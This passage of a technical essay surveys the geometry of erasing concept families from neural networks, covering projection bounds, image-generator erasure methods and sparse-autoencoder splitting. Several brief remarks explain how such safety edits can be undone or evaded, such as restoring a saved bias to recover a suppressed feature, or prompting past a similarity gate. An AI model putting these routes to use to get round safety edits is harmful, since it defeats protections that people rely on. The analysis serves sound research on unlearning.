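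Capacity also determines how much a plain deletion damages other features. Projecting out a feature's direction removes a fraction cos² θ of every other feature's squared length, where θ is the angle between the two features. When all features have length one, these losses add up to 1/Cᵢ − 1, where Cᵢ is the deleted feature's capacity. Deleting a feature with a capacity of 1 therefore leaves the others unchanged. Deleting one feature of the pentagon removes 1.5 of the other four features' 4 total units of squared length.

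In a toy model that Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly, the most important features each get a whole dimension, the least important get none, and those in between share dimensions. Features share if their importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ is a threshold that depends on how many dimensions are available and k is the features' kurtosis, which is high when they are usually absent. No features share dimensions when k is 3 or less, and the range spans a factor of ten when k is 21. If real networks behave similarly, concepts that are rare in the training data but still useful, such as the details of pathogen biology, are likely to share dimensions with others.

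Removing a family of concepts would not harm other concepts if the family's members shared dimensions only with each other. Scherlis and colleagues prove that when a network uses all its capacity, its features divide into groups, and each feature interferes only with others in its group. If a family coincided with one of these groups, an editor could delete it without harming the other features. But their toy model always forms a single large group, and nothing in the theory requires the features in a group to be related in meaning.

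Samanta and colleagues found that how often features occur together can influence which ones share dimensions. They trained 1,200 small autoencoders and varied how often two features appeared together. The two ended up in nearly opposite directions in 13 of 240 models when they occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together. Preventing them from occurring together also made each one rarer, so exclusivity may not explain the whole increase. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that weight decay, a training setting that adjusts the size of the weights, changes the degree of superposition in toy models with 1,000 features.

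### Deleting one direction and keeping another

Let v be the direction of a concept to remove, u the direction of one to keep, and ρ the cosine of the angle between them. Orthogonal projection deletes v but leaves u with a fraction 1 − ρ² of its squared length. An oblique projection can preserve more of u. Samanta and colleagues work out what it takes to find a linear map P that deletes v and leaves u unchanged, so that Pv = 0 and Pu = u.

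The proof takes three lines. Write u as ρv + √(1 − ρ²) s, where s is a unit vector perpendicular to v. Applying P to both sides gives u = √(1 − ρ²) Ps, because P deletes v. Therefore Ps = u / √(1 − ρ²), so P stretches s, a vector of length one, to a length of 1 / √(1 − ρ²). The *norm* of a linear map is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, so

norm of P ≥ 1 / √(1 − ρ²).

| Cosine ρ | Squared length of u after orthogonal projection | Smallest norm of a map that keeps u |
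|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 7.09 |
| 1 or −1 | 0 | no such map exists |

A map with the smallest norm always exists, and at least one such map leaves every vector perpendicular to both u and v unchanged. If the cosine between u and v is 1 or −1, they lie on the same line, so a linear map that deletes one must delete the other.

The stretching harms other concepts. Suppose the cosine is 0.9 and a third concept lies along s. Before the edit, a later layer that detects u by its dot product registers the third concept at 0.44. After the edit, it registers 2.29, about five times as much. The edit preserves u and deletes v, but it also creates a strong false signal for u whenever the third concept appears. The bound describes the worst vector, so this hardly matters in practice if the inputs rarely vary along s.

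An editor might accept small errors to avoid the stretching. Suppose she lets u change by at most δ, leaves at most ε of v, and allows a norm of at most K. Then

δ + |ρ|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − ρ²).

When the cosine is 0.99 and the norm is at most 2, the right-hand side is 0.72. Deleting v completely changes u by at least 72 per cent of its length, while keeping u exactly as it is leaves at least 73 per cent of v.

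### From one direction to a block

The bound extends to a family. Let F be the span of the family's directions and R the span of the retained directions. A map that deletes F and preserves R must delete the direction in F and preserve the direction in R that lie closest together. The angle θ between those two directions is the *smallest principal angle* of the subspaces. Using cos θ as the cosine in the earlier bound shows that the map's norm is at least 1 / sin θ.

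The angle between a retained direction and the span of the family can be much smaller than the angle between any listed pair of concepts. Suppose the family's directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the editor wants to keep (0.7, 0.7, 0.14). The retained direction has a cosine of 0.7 with each member of the family, so deleting only one member requires an edit with a norm of 1.4. Deleting both requires a norm of 7.1, because 98 per cent of the retained direction's squared length lies in the plane they span.

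Small overlaps accumulate in the same way. Suppose a retained direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with each of 99 perpendicular directions in a family. A linear map that deletes one of the 99 while keeping the retained direction requires a norm of 1.005, which is barely noticeable. Deleting all of them requires a norm of 10, because together they contain 99 per cent of the retained direction's squared length. With a hundredth such direction, the block contains the retained direction entirely, and no linear map can delete one and keep the other. Each added dimension can therefore make selectivity worse, which is not true of disconnection. An editor who measures collateral damage one concept at a time can find almost none and still destroy a retained concept when she deletes the block.

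Exact separation is impossible whenever F and R have a direction in common. They must have one if their dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the whole space. In a representation with 4,096 dimensions that stores 20,000 concepts, the directions to keep would normally fill the space by themselves. No linear map could then preserve them all while deleting even one concept. Elhage and colleagues define superposition by a closely related condition, that the matrix of dot products between all the features has no inverse.

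The average damage may still be small. An orthogonal projection that deletes k of d dimensions removes on average k/d of a random direction's squared length, because each dimension carries on average 1/d of it. Deleting 40 of 4,096 dimensions removes on average about 1 per cent of a random retained direction's squared length, while deleting two of four removes half.

Relying on this average means assuming that the retained concepts lie in random directions relative to the family, and concepts related to the family probably don't. Even when the average loss is 1 per cent, preserving the retained concepts exactly can require a map with a large norm. If the retained directions span 4,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, a random family direction has on average only 96/4,096, or 2.3 per cent, of its squared length outside their span. Deleting that one direction without changing any of the retained ones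 requires a map with a norm of about 6.5, and deleting a block that contains it requires a norm at least as large.

### Formulas for editing several concepts at once

An editor can also specify the result she wants for each concept's score, meaning the dot product of the representation with the concept's vector. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, do this to find out which sets of concepts an image classifier needs for its predictions. They put the concept vectors in the columns of a matrix C. For a representation z, the scores are Cᵀz. The editor lists the desired scores in a vector t, with zero for each concept to erase and the original score for each concept to keep. The edited representation is

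r = z − CG⁺(Cᵀz − t),

where G = CᵀC is the *Gram matrix*, which contains the dot products between all pairs of concept vectors, and G⁺ is its pseudoinverse. If G has an ordinary inverse, multiplying r by Cᵀ gives exactly t.

With two concept vectors of length one and cosine ρ, the formula that erases c₁ and keeps the score for c₂ becomes

r = z − s₁(c₁ − ρc₂) / (1 − ρ²),

where s₁ is the original score for c₁. The subtracted vector has length |s₁| / √(1 − ρ²), the same factor as in the norm bound. For a score of 1, an ordinary projection subtracts a vector of length 1, while this edit subtracts one of length 2.29 at a cosine of 0.9 and 7.09 at 0.99. Small errors in the concept vectors grow accordingly.

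The formula becomes unstable when the concept vectors are nearly linearly dependent. When two vectors have a cosine of 0.9999, the subtracted vector has a length of about 71. If the two vectors are identical, G has no inverse, and using the pseudoinverse gives a subtracted vector of length 0.5. This halves both scores, so the edit neither erases one concept nor keeps the other. In nearly dependent cases, the result can depend on how small a number the software treats as zero. Large vocabularies make such cases more likely, and a vocabulary with more concepts than dimensions always has a singular Gram matrix.

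A score of zero doesn't show that a concept has been removed either. Suppose an image contains only the first concept, so that z = c₁, and the cosine between the two concept vectors is 0.9. The edit changes the scores from 1 and 0.9 to 0 and 0.9, because it preserves the whole score for the second concept, including the part that came from the first. A linear predictor can still use the second score to get some information about whether the first concept was present.

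Removing a concept from an image generator by editing its weights raises the same problem. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study edits to the matrices that process the text embedding in attention layers. One popular method, Unified Concept Editing, redirects the target concept's embedding to a neutral result while trying to leave other embeddings alone, by minimising the sum of squared errors across all of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can change a retained concept by at least a fixed fraction of the change in the target.

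Suppose the editor wants to keep the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) and redirect (0.6, 0.8). She can't do both exactly, because the retained embeddings span the plane. The least-squares solution moves the target only half as far as she intended, and it also moves the retained embeddings by 30 and 40 per cent of the intended change. If the target lay outside the span of the retained embeddings, this method could satisfy every condition exactly.

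Zhang and colleagues instead require the edit to leave the retained embeddings unchanged. Their formula divides by the length of the part of the target outside the retained span. For a target of length one with cosine ρ to that span, the change in the weights is again 1 / √(1 − ρ²) times as large as it would be without overlap. If the span contains the target, the formula would divide by zero, and no such edit exists.

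### Two features on one axis

Samanta and colleagues tested the extreme case in autoencoders that compress 16 features into four dimensions. Each feature appeared in 10 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. They fixed the encoder so that two features, A and B, had a chosen cosine similarity. They trained 100 models at each of 15 similarities from 0 to −1, then tried to remove B.

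The next table compares interventions on 30 separately trained models in which A and B point in opposite directions. AUROC is the probability that an input with B scores above an input without it, so 0.5 is chance. The last column is the average error for all 15 features other than B.

| Intervention | AUROC for B | Error for A | Error for retained features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
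| Delete B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Divide B's output by 17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Train the decoder to suppress B | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

Both edits to the representation removed B from the output and more than doubled the error for A. Always reporting A as absent would give an expected error of 0.041, so the edits destroyed A almost completely. Because the features are independent, the covariance between the representation and B's label lies exactly along B's direction. A shares that direction, so LEACE could not avoid the loss of A.

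Deleting B's direction raised the total error for the 15 retained features by about 0.072, and A accounts for only 0.025 of that. Error also rose for the other 14 because the edit deleted one of the four dimensions that all 16 features share.

Suppressing B's output did not affect A, because each output has its own weights and the encoder didn't change. The training objective penalises the reconstruction error and the size of B's output together, and the combined penalty is lowest when that output is one seventeenth of its correct value. An output scaled down this way still ranks inputs as well as before, so the objective does not require the network to lose its ability to detect B. In practice, training usually pushed the output below the ReLU's threshold, making it zero for almost every input.

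Restoring the bias of B's output reversed much of this, but the recovered detector was far from perfect. In the main set's 100 models with opposite directions, its AUROC was 0.815. With a threshold that allowed about 1 per cent false alarms, it found 35.5 per cent of inputs with B. Its average error on those inputs fell from 0.397 to 0.223. Recovery did not require shared directions, because restoring the bias raised AUROC to 0.811 even when A and B were perpendicular.

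A larger output does not by itself prove recovery. Samanta and colleagues also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which made the negative scores hidden by the ReLU positive. B's output increased, but its AUROC was 0.159, much worse than chance, because the output was larger when only A was present.

When the encoder trained at the same rate as the decoder, the length of B's vector fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.501. A linear probe on the representation reached 0.511, compared with 0.867 when the encoder was fixed. But the representation still contained information about B, since a probe built from decision trees reached 0.722. Adding a little noise to the representation reduced that to 0.502.

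The loss on the retained features caused most of this shrinkage. When the researchers trained only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on B, B's vector still shrank to 0.0025. When they also removed B from the inputs, its vector stayed at 0.2. An independent feature disturbs the reconstruction of the others without helping to predict them, so training reduces its influence. If B were instead correlated with a retained feature, as members of a family often are with related concepts, training might preserve part of B because it would help predict that feature.

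Other architectures gave different results. With a second trainable layer, restoring the bias raised AUROC only to 0.538. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the suppressed output was about 20 times smaller than before, but its AUROC was still 0.851, so there was little to recover.

These results are for tiny networks with known, independent features. The recovery also requires a saved copy of the original bias, which an outside attacker may not have. Samanta and colleagues removed one feature at a time, so their experiments don't test removing a block, and they don't claim that language models behave the same way. But it follows from algebra that no linear map can separate two opposite directions in a network of any size.

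### Damage to related concepts in image generators

Nobody knows the exact directions of all the concepts in a real network, so researchers measure collateral damage from the network's output. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) removed cartoon characters, artistic styles and celebrities from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. They attribute much of the damage to structure the target shares with other concepts, such as the general appearance of cartoons or faces.

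The next table shows the results for removing Snoopy. The first row shows how well images made from Snoopy prompts match the name. A lower score means stronger removal, and the unedited model scores 28.51. The other rows give the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the edited model's images of a retained concept differ statistically from the original ones, so lower is better.

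| Concept | MACE | SPM | AdaVD | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy (match score) | 20.78 | 23.89 | 20.28 | 19.42 |
| Mickey Mouse (FID) | 118.01 | 33.06 | 5.72 | 4.43 |
| SpongeBob (FID) | 111.90 | 34.70 | 8.56 | 7.42 |
| Pikachu (FID) | 81.99 | 23.89 | 5.79 | 4.74 |
| Dog (FID) | 43.27 | 19.61 | 2.32 | 1.95 |
| Legislator (FID) | 65.97 | 18.26 | 6.07 | 5.32 |

MACE and SPM, which train changes to the model, damaged the three other cartoon characters more than dogs or legislators, as one would expect if related concepts share directions. The pattern is weaker for AdaVD and for CARE, the method Upman and colleagues propose. Both edit the vectors inside attention layers while the model runs, and both changed legislators more than Pikachu. Comparisons between concepts are rough because FID also depends on how varied the images of a concept are.

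AdaVD subtracts each vector's component along the target's direction. CARE first changes that direction, using a small set of other concepts as anchors that represent what the editor wants to protect. If t is the target's vector and the rows of B are the vectors of M anchors, CARE uses

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t.

The inverse reduces the parts of t that it shares with the anchors. Suppose t = (1, 1), where the first coordinate is shared with retained concepts and the second is specific to the target. If the average of the squared anchors is 1 in the first coordinate and 0 in the second, a γ of 0.5 gives d = (0.67, 2). Projecting out d removes 10 per cent of the squared length of a retained concept at (1, 0), whereas projecting out t would remove 50 per cent. But the target becomes (0.6, −0.2), so 20 per cent of its squared length remains.

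Lower values of γ protect the retained concepts more but remove less of the target. When Upman and colleagues tried to remove Bruce Lee with γ at 0.1, the removal failed: the match score for his name was 30.01, close to the unedited model's 30.77. Raising γ to 0.2 lowered the score to 17.19 but raised the FID for Tom Cruise from 4.42 to 6.53. Choosing anchors too similar to the target also weakened the removal, raising the score from 17.19 to 22.88.

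The experiments with several characters come closest to removing a family. These are the FID values for CARE:

| Characters removed | Pikachu | Dog | Legislator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 4.74 | 1.95 | 5.32 |
| Snoopy and Mickey Mouse | 4.98 | 2.18 | 5.34 |
| Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob | 6.86 | 2.27 | 5.55 |

Removing three characters instead of one increased the damage to Pikachu by 45 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for dogs and 4 per cent for legislators. Under AdaVD, the damage to each increased by about 20 per cent, so Pikachu, the related character, was not disproportionately affected. CARE also removed Mickey less completely than AdaVD did when Snoopy and Mickey were removed together. Mickey's match score was 22.55 under CARE and 19.93 under AdaVD, compared with 26.57 in the unedited model.

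This supports the geometric account only indirectly, because Upman and colleagues don't report the angles between concepts. They also don't report how much results vary between repeated runs, and they copied the figures for earlier methods from the AdaVD paper instead of running those methods. Small differences between AdaVD and CARE may therefore not be meaningful. The largest differences, such as 118 against 4 for Mickey Mouse, are too big for these problems to explain.

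### Edits that avoid some of the damage

When concepts overlap, an editor can choose which claim to weaken. The table shows what three linear edits do when the unit vectors v (the direction to remove) and u (the direction to keep) have a cosine of 0.9.

| Edit | Length left of v | Length left of u | Largest stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract everything along v | 0 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Oblique projection that deletes v and keeps u | 0 | 1 | 2.29 |
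| Subtract only the part of v perpendicular to u | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The oblique projection satisfies both conditions but can amplify other signals, as the stretching in SPLINCE showed. Retraining the later layers after an ordinary projection doesn't avoid this problem. Those layers can amplify the remaining 0.44 of u back to its original strength, but they also amplify any noise along that direction by the same factor of 2.29.

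*OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes only the part of an unwanted concept that is perpendicular to the concepts being protected. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a representation as a combination of many mostly inactive features, to find features that respond to nudity. It deletes these temporarily to see which harmless features change most, then removes only the part of the nudity features that lies outside the span of those harmless ones. Detections of nudity in images generated from a standard set of risky prompts fell from 646 to 5. The score for how well images match ordinary prompts hardly changed, going from 31.34 to 31.33.

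The paper also reports an FID of 1.15 on ordinary prompts, compared with 16.64 to 22.87 for earlier methods. A gap this large would be surprising if every figure used the same reference images, so it needs independent confirmation. The low number of detections is good evidence about the output on the prompts tested for nudity. But the edit by design leaves the part of the nudity direction that overlaps with protected features, so it does not certify that the concept is absent from the model's representations.

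A nonlinear edit can also act only when the unwanted concept is present. Suppose A and B lie in opposite directions along one axis, so that the coordinate on that axis is the strength of B minus the strength of A. To remove B, an editor can replace positive values with zero and leave negative ones alone. This removes B completely from inputs that contain only B without changing inputs that contain only A, which no linear map can do. The one-sided projection that spared cyan in the colour network works the same way.

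The method fails when both features are present. If A has strength 0.6 and B has 0.3, the coordinate is −0.3, the same as if A were present alone at 0.3. Samanta and colleagues point out that no function of the representation can give the right answer in both cases. In their data, B accompanies A in only one input in ten, so the average damage is small. A family is more likely to cause this problem. If A shares its dimensions with ten independent members of a family, each present in a tenth of inputs, at least one of them accompanies A 65 per cent of the time. With forty members, the figure is 98.5 per cent. The overlap is rarer for a family like hues, where each object has only one.

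One way to remove concepts is to break the representation into separate concepts and rebuild it without the unwanted ones, but rebuilding can cause damage even when nothing is removed. Canizales and colleagues tried this approach with SPLiCE, which describes each representation as a combination of a few concepts. For one classifier, VGG19, rebuilding often changed the prediction when no concept had been erased, so they dropped the method for that network.

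If an edit acts only when it detects the concept, removal also depends on the detector. AdaVD and CARE protect the retained concepts with a gate that turns the subtraction on when a vector is similar enough to the target. An attacker can try to evade this gate with a prompt that produces the concept through a less similar vector, which may leave the gate mostly closed.

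## Finding the whole family in a network that is already trained

So far, the editor has mostly known which directions encode the family. In a trained network she has to find them, and proving that a block is disconnected doesn't show that the whole family has been removed if some members lie outside the block. If she has labels for every member, she can use the directions that covary with the labels, as LEACE does. Otherwise she has to infer the block from the members she knows or from patterns in the activations, then check whether it also covers the members she doesn't know.

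An editor can test whether a block is complete by leaving out a member on purpose. For example, the editor could build a block from Monday to Saturday, delete it, and check whether a probe can still recognise Sunday. If the seven days have mutually perpendicular directions, the block has six dimensions and deleting it leaves Sunday unchanged. If the days lie on a circle around zero, any two of them span the plane that contains all seven, so deleting the block also removes Sunday. How much the editor can establish from a list of known members therefore depends on the geometry of the family.

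### The circle of weekdays

Circles of this kind exist in real language models. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found weekdays and months arranged in calendar order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. An idealised weekday circle has these coordinates:

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
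| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first coordinate can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, so a network that had only this coordinate couldn't tell whether the day two days later is Thursday or Tuesday. The second coordinate puts Monday between Thursday and Friday, but it has a different value for every day, so deleting only the first coordinate leaves every day recognisable.

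Engels and colleagues call a multidimensional feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that either are statistically independent or form a mixture. Latitude and longitude, for example, are roughly independent for place names. In a mixture, one part is constant for some of the inputs, so those inputs need fewer dimensions. If each dog breed has its own axis, for instance, an input about a poodle has a value of zero on every other breed's axis. They call any other multidimensional feature *irreducible*.

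Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. To test for independence, they rotate a two-dimensional feature through 1,000 angles and take the lowest mutual information between its two coordinates. To test for a mixture, they search for the line along which a narrow band holds the largest share of inputs. The band's half-width is a tenth of the inputs' typical distance from its centre. If seven equally common breeds lie on separate axes, a band can hold six of them, or 86 per cent of inputs, whereas on the weekday circle it can hold only two days, or 29 per cent. High mutual information and a low share in the band suggest that a feature is irreducible. The clusters for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 candidates from GPT-2.

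Engels and colleagues then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation for the day to another point on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average, because other parts of the activation might also encode the day and interfere. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the plane contains enough information for the calculation, though it may not contain everything about the day. Their plots also show a third direction, for the strength of the feature, which makes the circle more like a cone. Removing only a two-dimensional block leaves that direction in place.

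### Categories and hierarchies

For broader families, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that a category forms a *simplex*, a shape whose k corners need k − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three members or a tetrahedron for four. They also propose that the vector for a general concept is perpendicular to the difference between that vector and the vector for a more specific concept. They tested this in the language model Gemma on 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

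Suppose biology is (1, 0, 0), genetics (1, 1, 0) and ecology (1, 0, 1). Genetics and ecology differ from biology by (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular to biology, as the proposal requires. Deleting the biology direction leaves those differences, so a probe can still recognise genetics and ecology. The block therefore has to include a direction for every subtopic. Any subtopic the editor forgets will remain, like Sunday in the perpendicular case.

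The simplex theorem assumes that the model can give the members any combination of probabilities, as the workshop poster *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs* (2024) states. The essay *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same shapes and right angles appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. The objection is serious because almost any k points form a simplex if the space has at least k − 1 dimensions, and random directions are nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces. A list of unrelated words would probably pass the same geometric test, so passing it is no evidence that a list of concepts is a natural family, let alone a complete one.

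Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, point out that Park and colleagues studied only the output layer and only single-token concepts. Sakata and colleagues instead examined intermediate layers and learned linear maps from a concept, such as Osaka, to its parent, Japan. They trained the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

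Among examples that Llama 3.1 8B itself answered correctly, the maps picked the correct parent for 93 per cent of organisations but only 52 per cent of research topics, which are the closest of the tested domains to a family like biology. The maps worked best when restricted to about 150 to 250 of the 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions in these models, but the remaining dimensions may also contain information about the hierarchy.

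### How sparse autoencoders break up a family

The sparse autoencoder, which Shi and colleagues used to find features that respond to nudity, is a widely used tool for finding a network's concepts without labels. Engels and colleagues found their circles by clustering the directions it learns. It has many more latents (internal units) than the representation has dimensions, for example 24,576 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2. An encoder gives each latent a non-negative activation aⱼ, which is usually zero. A decoder multiplies each latent's direction dⱼ by its activation and adds up the results to reconstruct the representation h. Training minimises

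½‖h − Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ,

where the second term keeps most activations at zero. Other versions instead allow only a fixed number of latents to be active. An engineer looks at the inputs that activate a latent, gives it a name such as "biology", and can then delete every latent whose name belongs to the family.

Each latent has only one direction, which causes problems for features that need several. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that training then tends to produce *splitting*, in which many latents each cover a small part of one feature. Suppose only one latent can be active at a time. To keep the reconstruction error on a circle below 5 per cent, the autoencoder needs 63 latents, each covering a short arc. For an error below 1 per cent it needs 315. More generally, if a feature has d dimensions and at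 most k < d latents can be active, the number needed for a relative error of ε grows at least as fast as

(1/ε)^((d − k)/k).

If d latents can be active together, d directions are enough, but the penalty on activations still favours splitting. Two perpendicular latents can reconstruct the vector (0.71, 0.71) with activations that total 1.41, whereas a third latent along the diagonal needs an activation of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any such in-between direction lowers the average loss if λ is small enough and the activations are optimal. The proof doesn't cover autoencoders that limit the number of active latents instead of penalising activation.

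Splitting makes it easy to overlook part of a family. In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that respond to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28 per cent of the activation of all 77, so deleting only those 12 would leave most of the activation in place.

The harm also depends on how she deletes a latent. She can subtract its contribution aⱼdⱼ, which changes only the inputs that activate it, or project out its direction for every input. Suppose each day of the week on the circle has its own latent, and she overlooks the one for Sunday. Subtracting the other six contributions leaves Sunday untouched, but projecting out their directions removes the whole plane that contains the circle, including Sunday. If the seven directions were perpendicular to each other, Sunday would survive both methods.

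*Absorption* occurs when a general latent does not activate on some inputs because a more specific latent already supplies its direction. Suppose (1, 0) is the direction for biology and (0, 1) is the direction for what is specific to viruses, so that a text about viruses has the representation (1, 1). Two latents along these directions need activations that add up to 2. A single virus latent along (0.71, 0.71) needs an activation of only 1.41, so a penalty on total activation favours it. The biology latent then activates on texts about genetics and ecology but not on texts about viruses.

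Subtracting the biology latent's contribution leaves texts about viruses at (1, 1), with their biology component intact. Projecting out the biology direction instead leaves them at (0, 1), which still identifies them as texts about viruses. Inspecting the biology latent wouldn't reveal that it misses these texts, because every text that does activate it is about biology.

### Autoencoders built from blocks

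Dalili and Mahdavi's remedy is an autoencoder whose basic unit is a block. It has K groups of r latents each. For each group, the encoder computes r numbers, pₖ = Eₖh. The autoencoder keeps the s groups with the longest vectors pₖ and sets the others to zero. Training minimises

‖h − Σ Dₖpₖ‖² + λ Σₖ ‖DₖEₖ‖∗,

where the first sum covers only the active groups. The second term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which shrinks dimensions that a group doesn't need. Using several latents within a group costs nothing extra in activation, so the incentive to add in-between directions disappears.

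They compared this design with three standard autoencoders on GPT-2, using the same number of decoder directions. One benchmark measures absorption for the first letters of words, and the other covers ten families, including weekdays, colours, countries and animals. Average absorption measures how much other latents contribute to a concept when its main latents don't fully account for it. Full absorption means that the main latents are inactive while another latent explains a substantial part of the concept. All figures are percentages.

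| Autoencoder | First letters, average | Families, average | Families, full | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7 | 52.7 | 25.0 | 99.6 |
| BatchTopK | 25.3 | 55.2 | 29.6 | 99.7 |
| Matryoshka | 37.5 | 46.4 | 25.2 | 99.6 |
| Subspace-aware | 11.3 | 23.9 | 10.9 | 98.7 |

Grouping latents halves the average absorption of families but slightly worsens reconstruction. The comparison for families is slightly uneven, because it treats a group of six latents as one unit but counts the other autoencoders' latents singly. The grouped design still does best on the first-letter benchmark, which counts single latents in every design. Its advantage depends on the settings. When twice as many latents could be active, its average absorption of families rose to 45.7 per cent, compared with 54.3 per cent for the best alternative. With full absorption at 10.9 per cent, an editor who subtracts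 only the main groups' contributions would still miss about one occurrence in nine.

A group of latents also encodes which member of the family is present. A linear classifier given only one group of six latents identified the correct member 86.2 per cent of the time, against 68.9 per cent for up to six latents from the best standard autoencoder. This accuracy does not show that the group is complete, because information about the family could remain after the group is deleted.

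Dalili and Mahdavi tested deletion in Mistral 7B with prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on", projecting out the eight-dimensional weekday group at the first "Monday" in one layer. The total probability of weekday names as the next word fell from 90.0 to 45.2 per cent, and a similar test with months lowered it from 86.1 to 40.9. Deleting random subspaces of the same size had no measurable effect. The group clearly matters, but this is far from complete removal. Some of the remaining probability may come from information outside the deleted subspace, from the sentence itself, which makes a day a likely next word, or from later words that had already picked up information about "Monday" in earlier layers. A probe for the particular day, trained on the edited activations, would help separate these explanations.

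### Whether a second autoencoder finds the same latents

If latents are features of the network, an autoencoder trained from a different random seed should find them again. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each setting, Li trained five autoencoders that differed only in their seed, and paired latents across them by how closely their directions agree. Li then subtracted the contribution of each latent in a pair separately and compared the two changes in the encoder's output. A pair passes if the squared difference between the changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first latent's change, so a partner that produces the same change at half the strength just passes.

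A latent might also lack a partner because the second autoencoder splits it into several latents. Li therefore tried replacing the partner with a combination of up to eight latents, and with a weighted sum of all latents in the second autoencoder. The table gives the number of passes among 2,560 pairs.

| Encoder and layer | Latents | Single partner | Up to eight latents | Weighted sum of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
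| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 304 | 345 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,058 | 1,104 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 1,795 | 1,852 |

When Li matched latents to an autoencoder with random directions, none of the pairs passed, so chance doesn't explain the passes. But many latents are specific to one training run. Of the 640 latents sampled in each of three settings, only 50, 211 and 368 had partners that passed in all four other autoencoders. Allowing combinations of up to eight latents added almost no passes, so the simple splitting of one latent into several can't explain most of the failures.

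The list of deleted latents therefore depends partly on the autoencoder used, and a second autoencoder might produce a different list. Blocks may be more stable. Li cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues that found subspaces recurring across seeds where single latents did not. Li's own combinations don't test this, because they subtract each latent's contribution, which depends on when that latent is active, instead of projecting out a shared subspace. Even a block that recurs in every run could be incomplete, since every run might miss the same rare member of the family.

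### What can be identified in principle

Some of this instability is unavoidable. Suppose images vary in two independent factors, x and y, each with a standard normal distribution. Define

a = (x + y)/√2 and b = (x − y)/√2.

The numbers a and b are also independent and standard normal, and they describe the same images equally well. An algorithm given only the images has no basis for choosing x and y over a and b. If it returns a and b, and the editor deletes a thinking it is x, b still has a correlation of 0.71 with x.

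Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many transformations mix every factor with every other and leave the distribution unchanged. Recovering the original factors therefore requires labels or further assumptions. For example, classical independent component analysis can recover them if the data are a linear mixture of the factors and at most one factor is normally distributed. Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that few concepts are active at once.

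The theorem applies to blocks too, since a transformation can mix members of the family with retained concepts. But a block needs less extra information than its individual coordinates do. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, study pairs of images that share some factors, the content c, and differ in the rest, the style s. They train an encoder g to minimise

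E‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x and x′ are the two images of a pair. The first term gives both images the same code, which excludes style. The second rewards a code with high entropy, which prevents the encoder from discarding content.

They prove that the best encoder produces g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. The code then contains all the information about the content and nothing else, although its individual coordinates can be any mixture of the content factors. The proof assumes that the image is a smooth, invertible function of content and style, that every part of the style can change within a pair, and that the number of content dimensions is known. It allows content to influence style.

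For deletion, the mixture inside a block doesn't matter. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the block and R is any rotation of them, then

(VR)(VR)ᵀ = VRRᵀVᵀ = VVᵀ,

so the projection is the same whichever coordinates the editor uses. An editor who wants to remove only Mondays has to find one particular direction in the weekday plane. To remove all weekdays, she only has to find the plane. In this respect a block can be easier to certify than a single direction.

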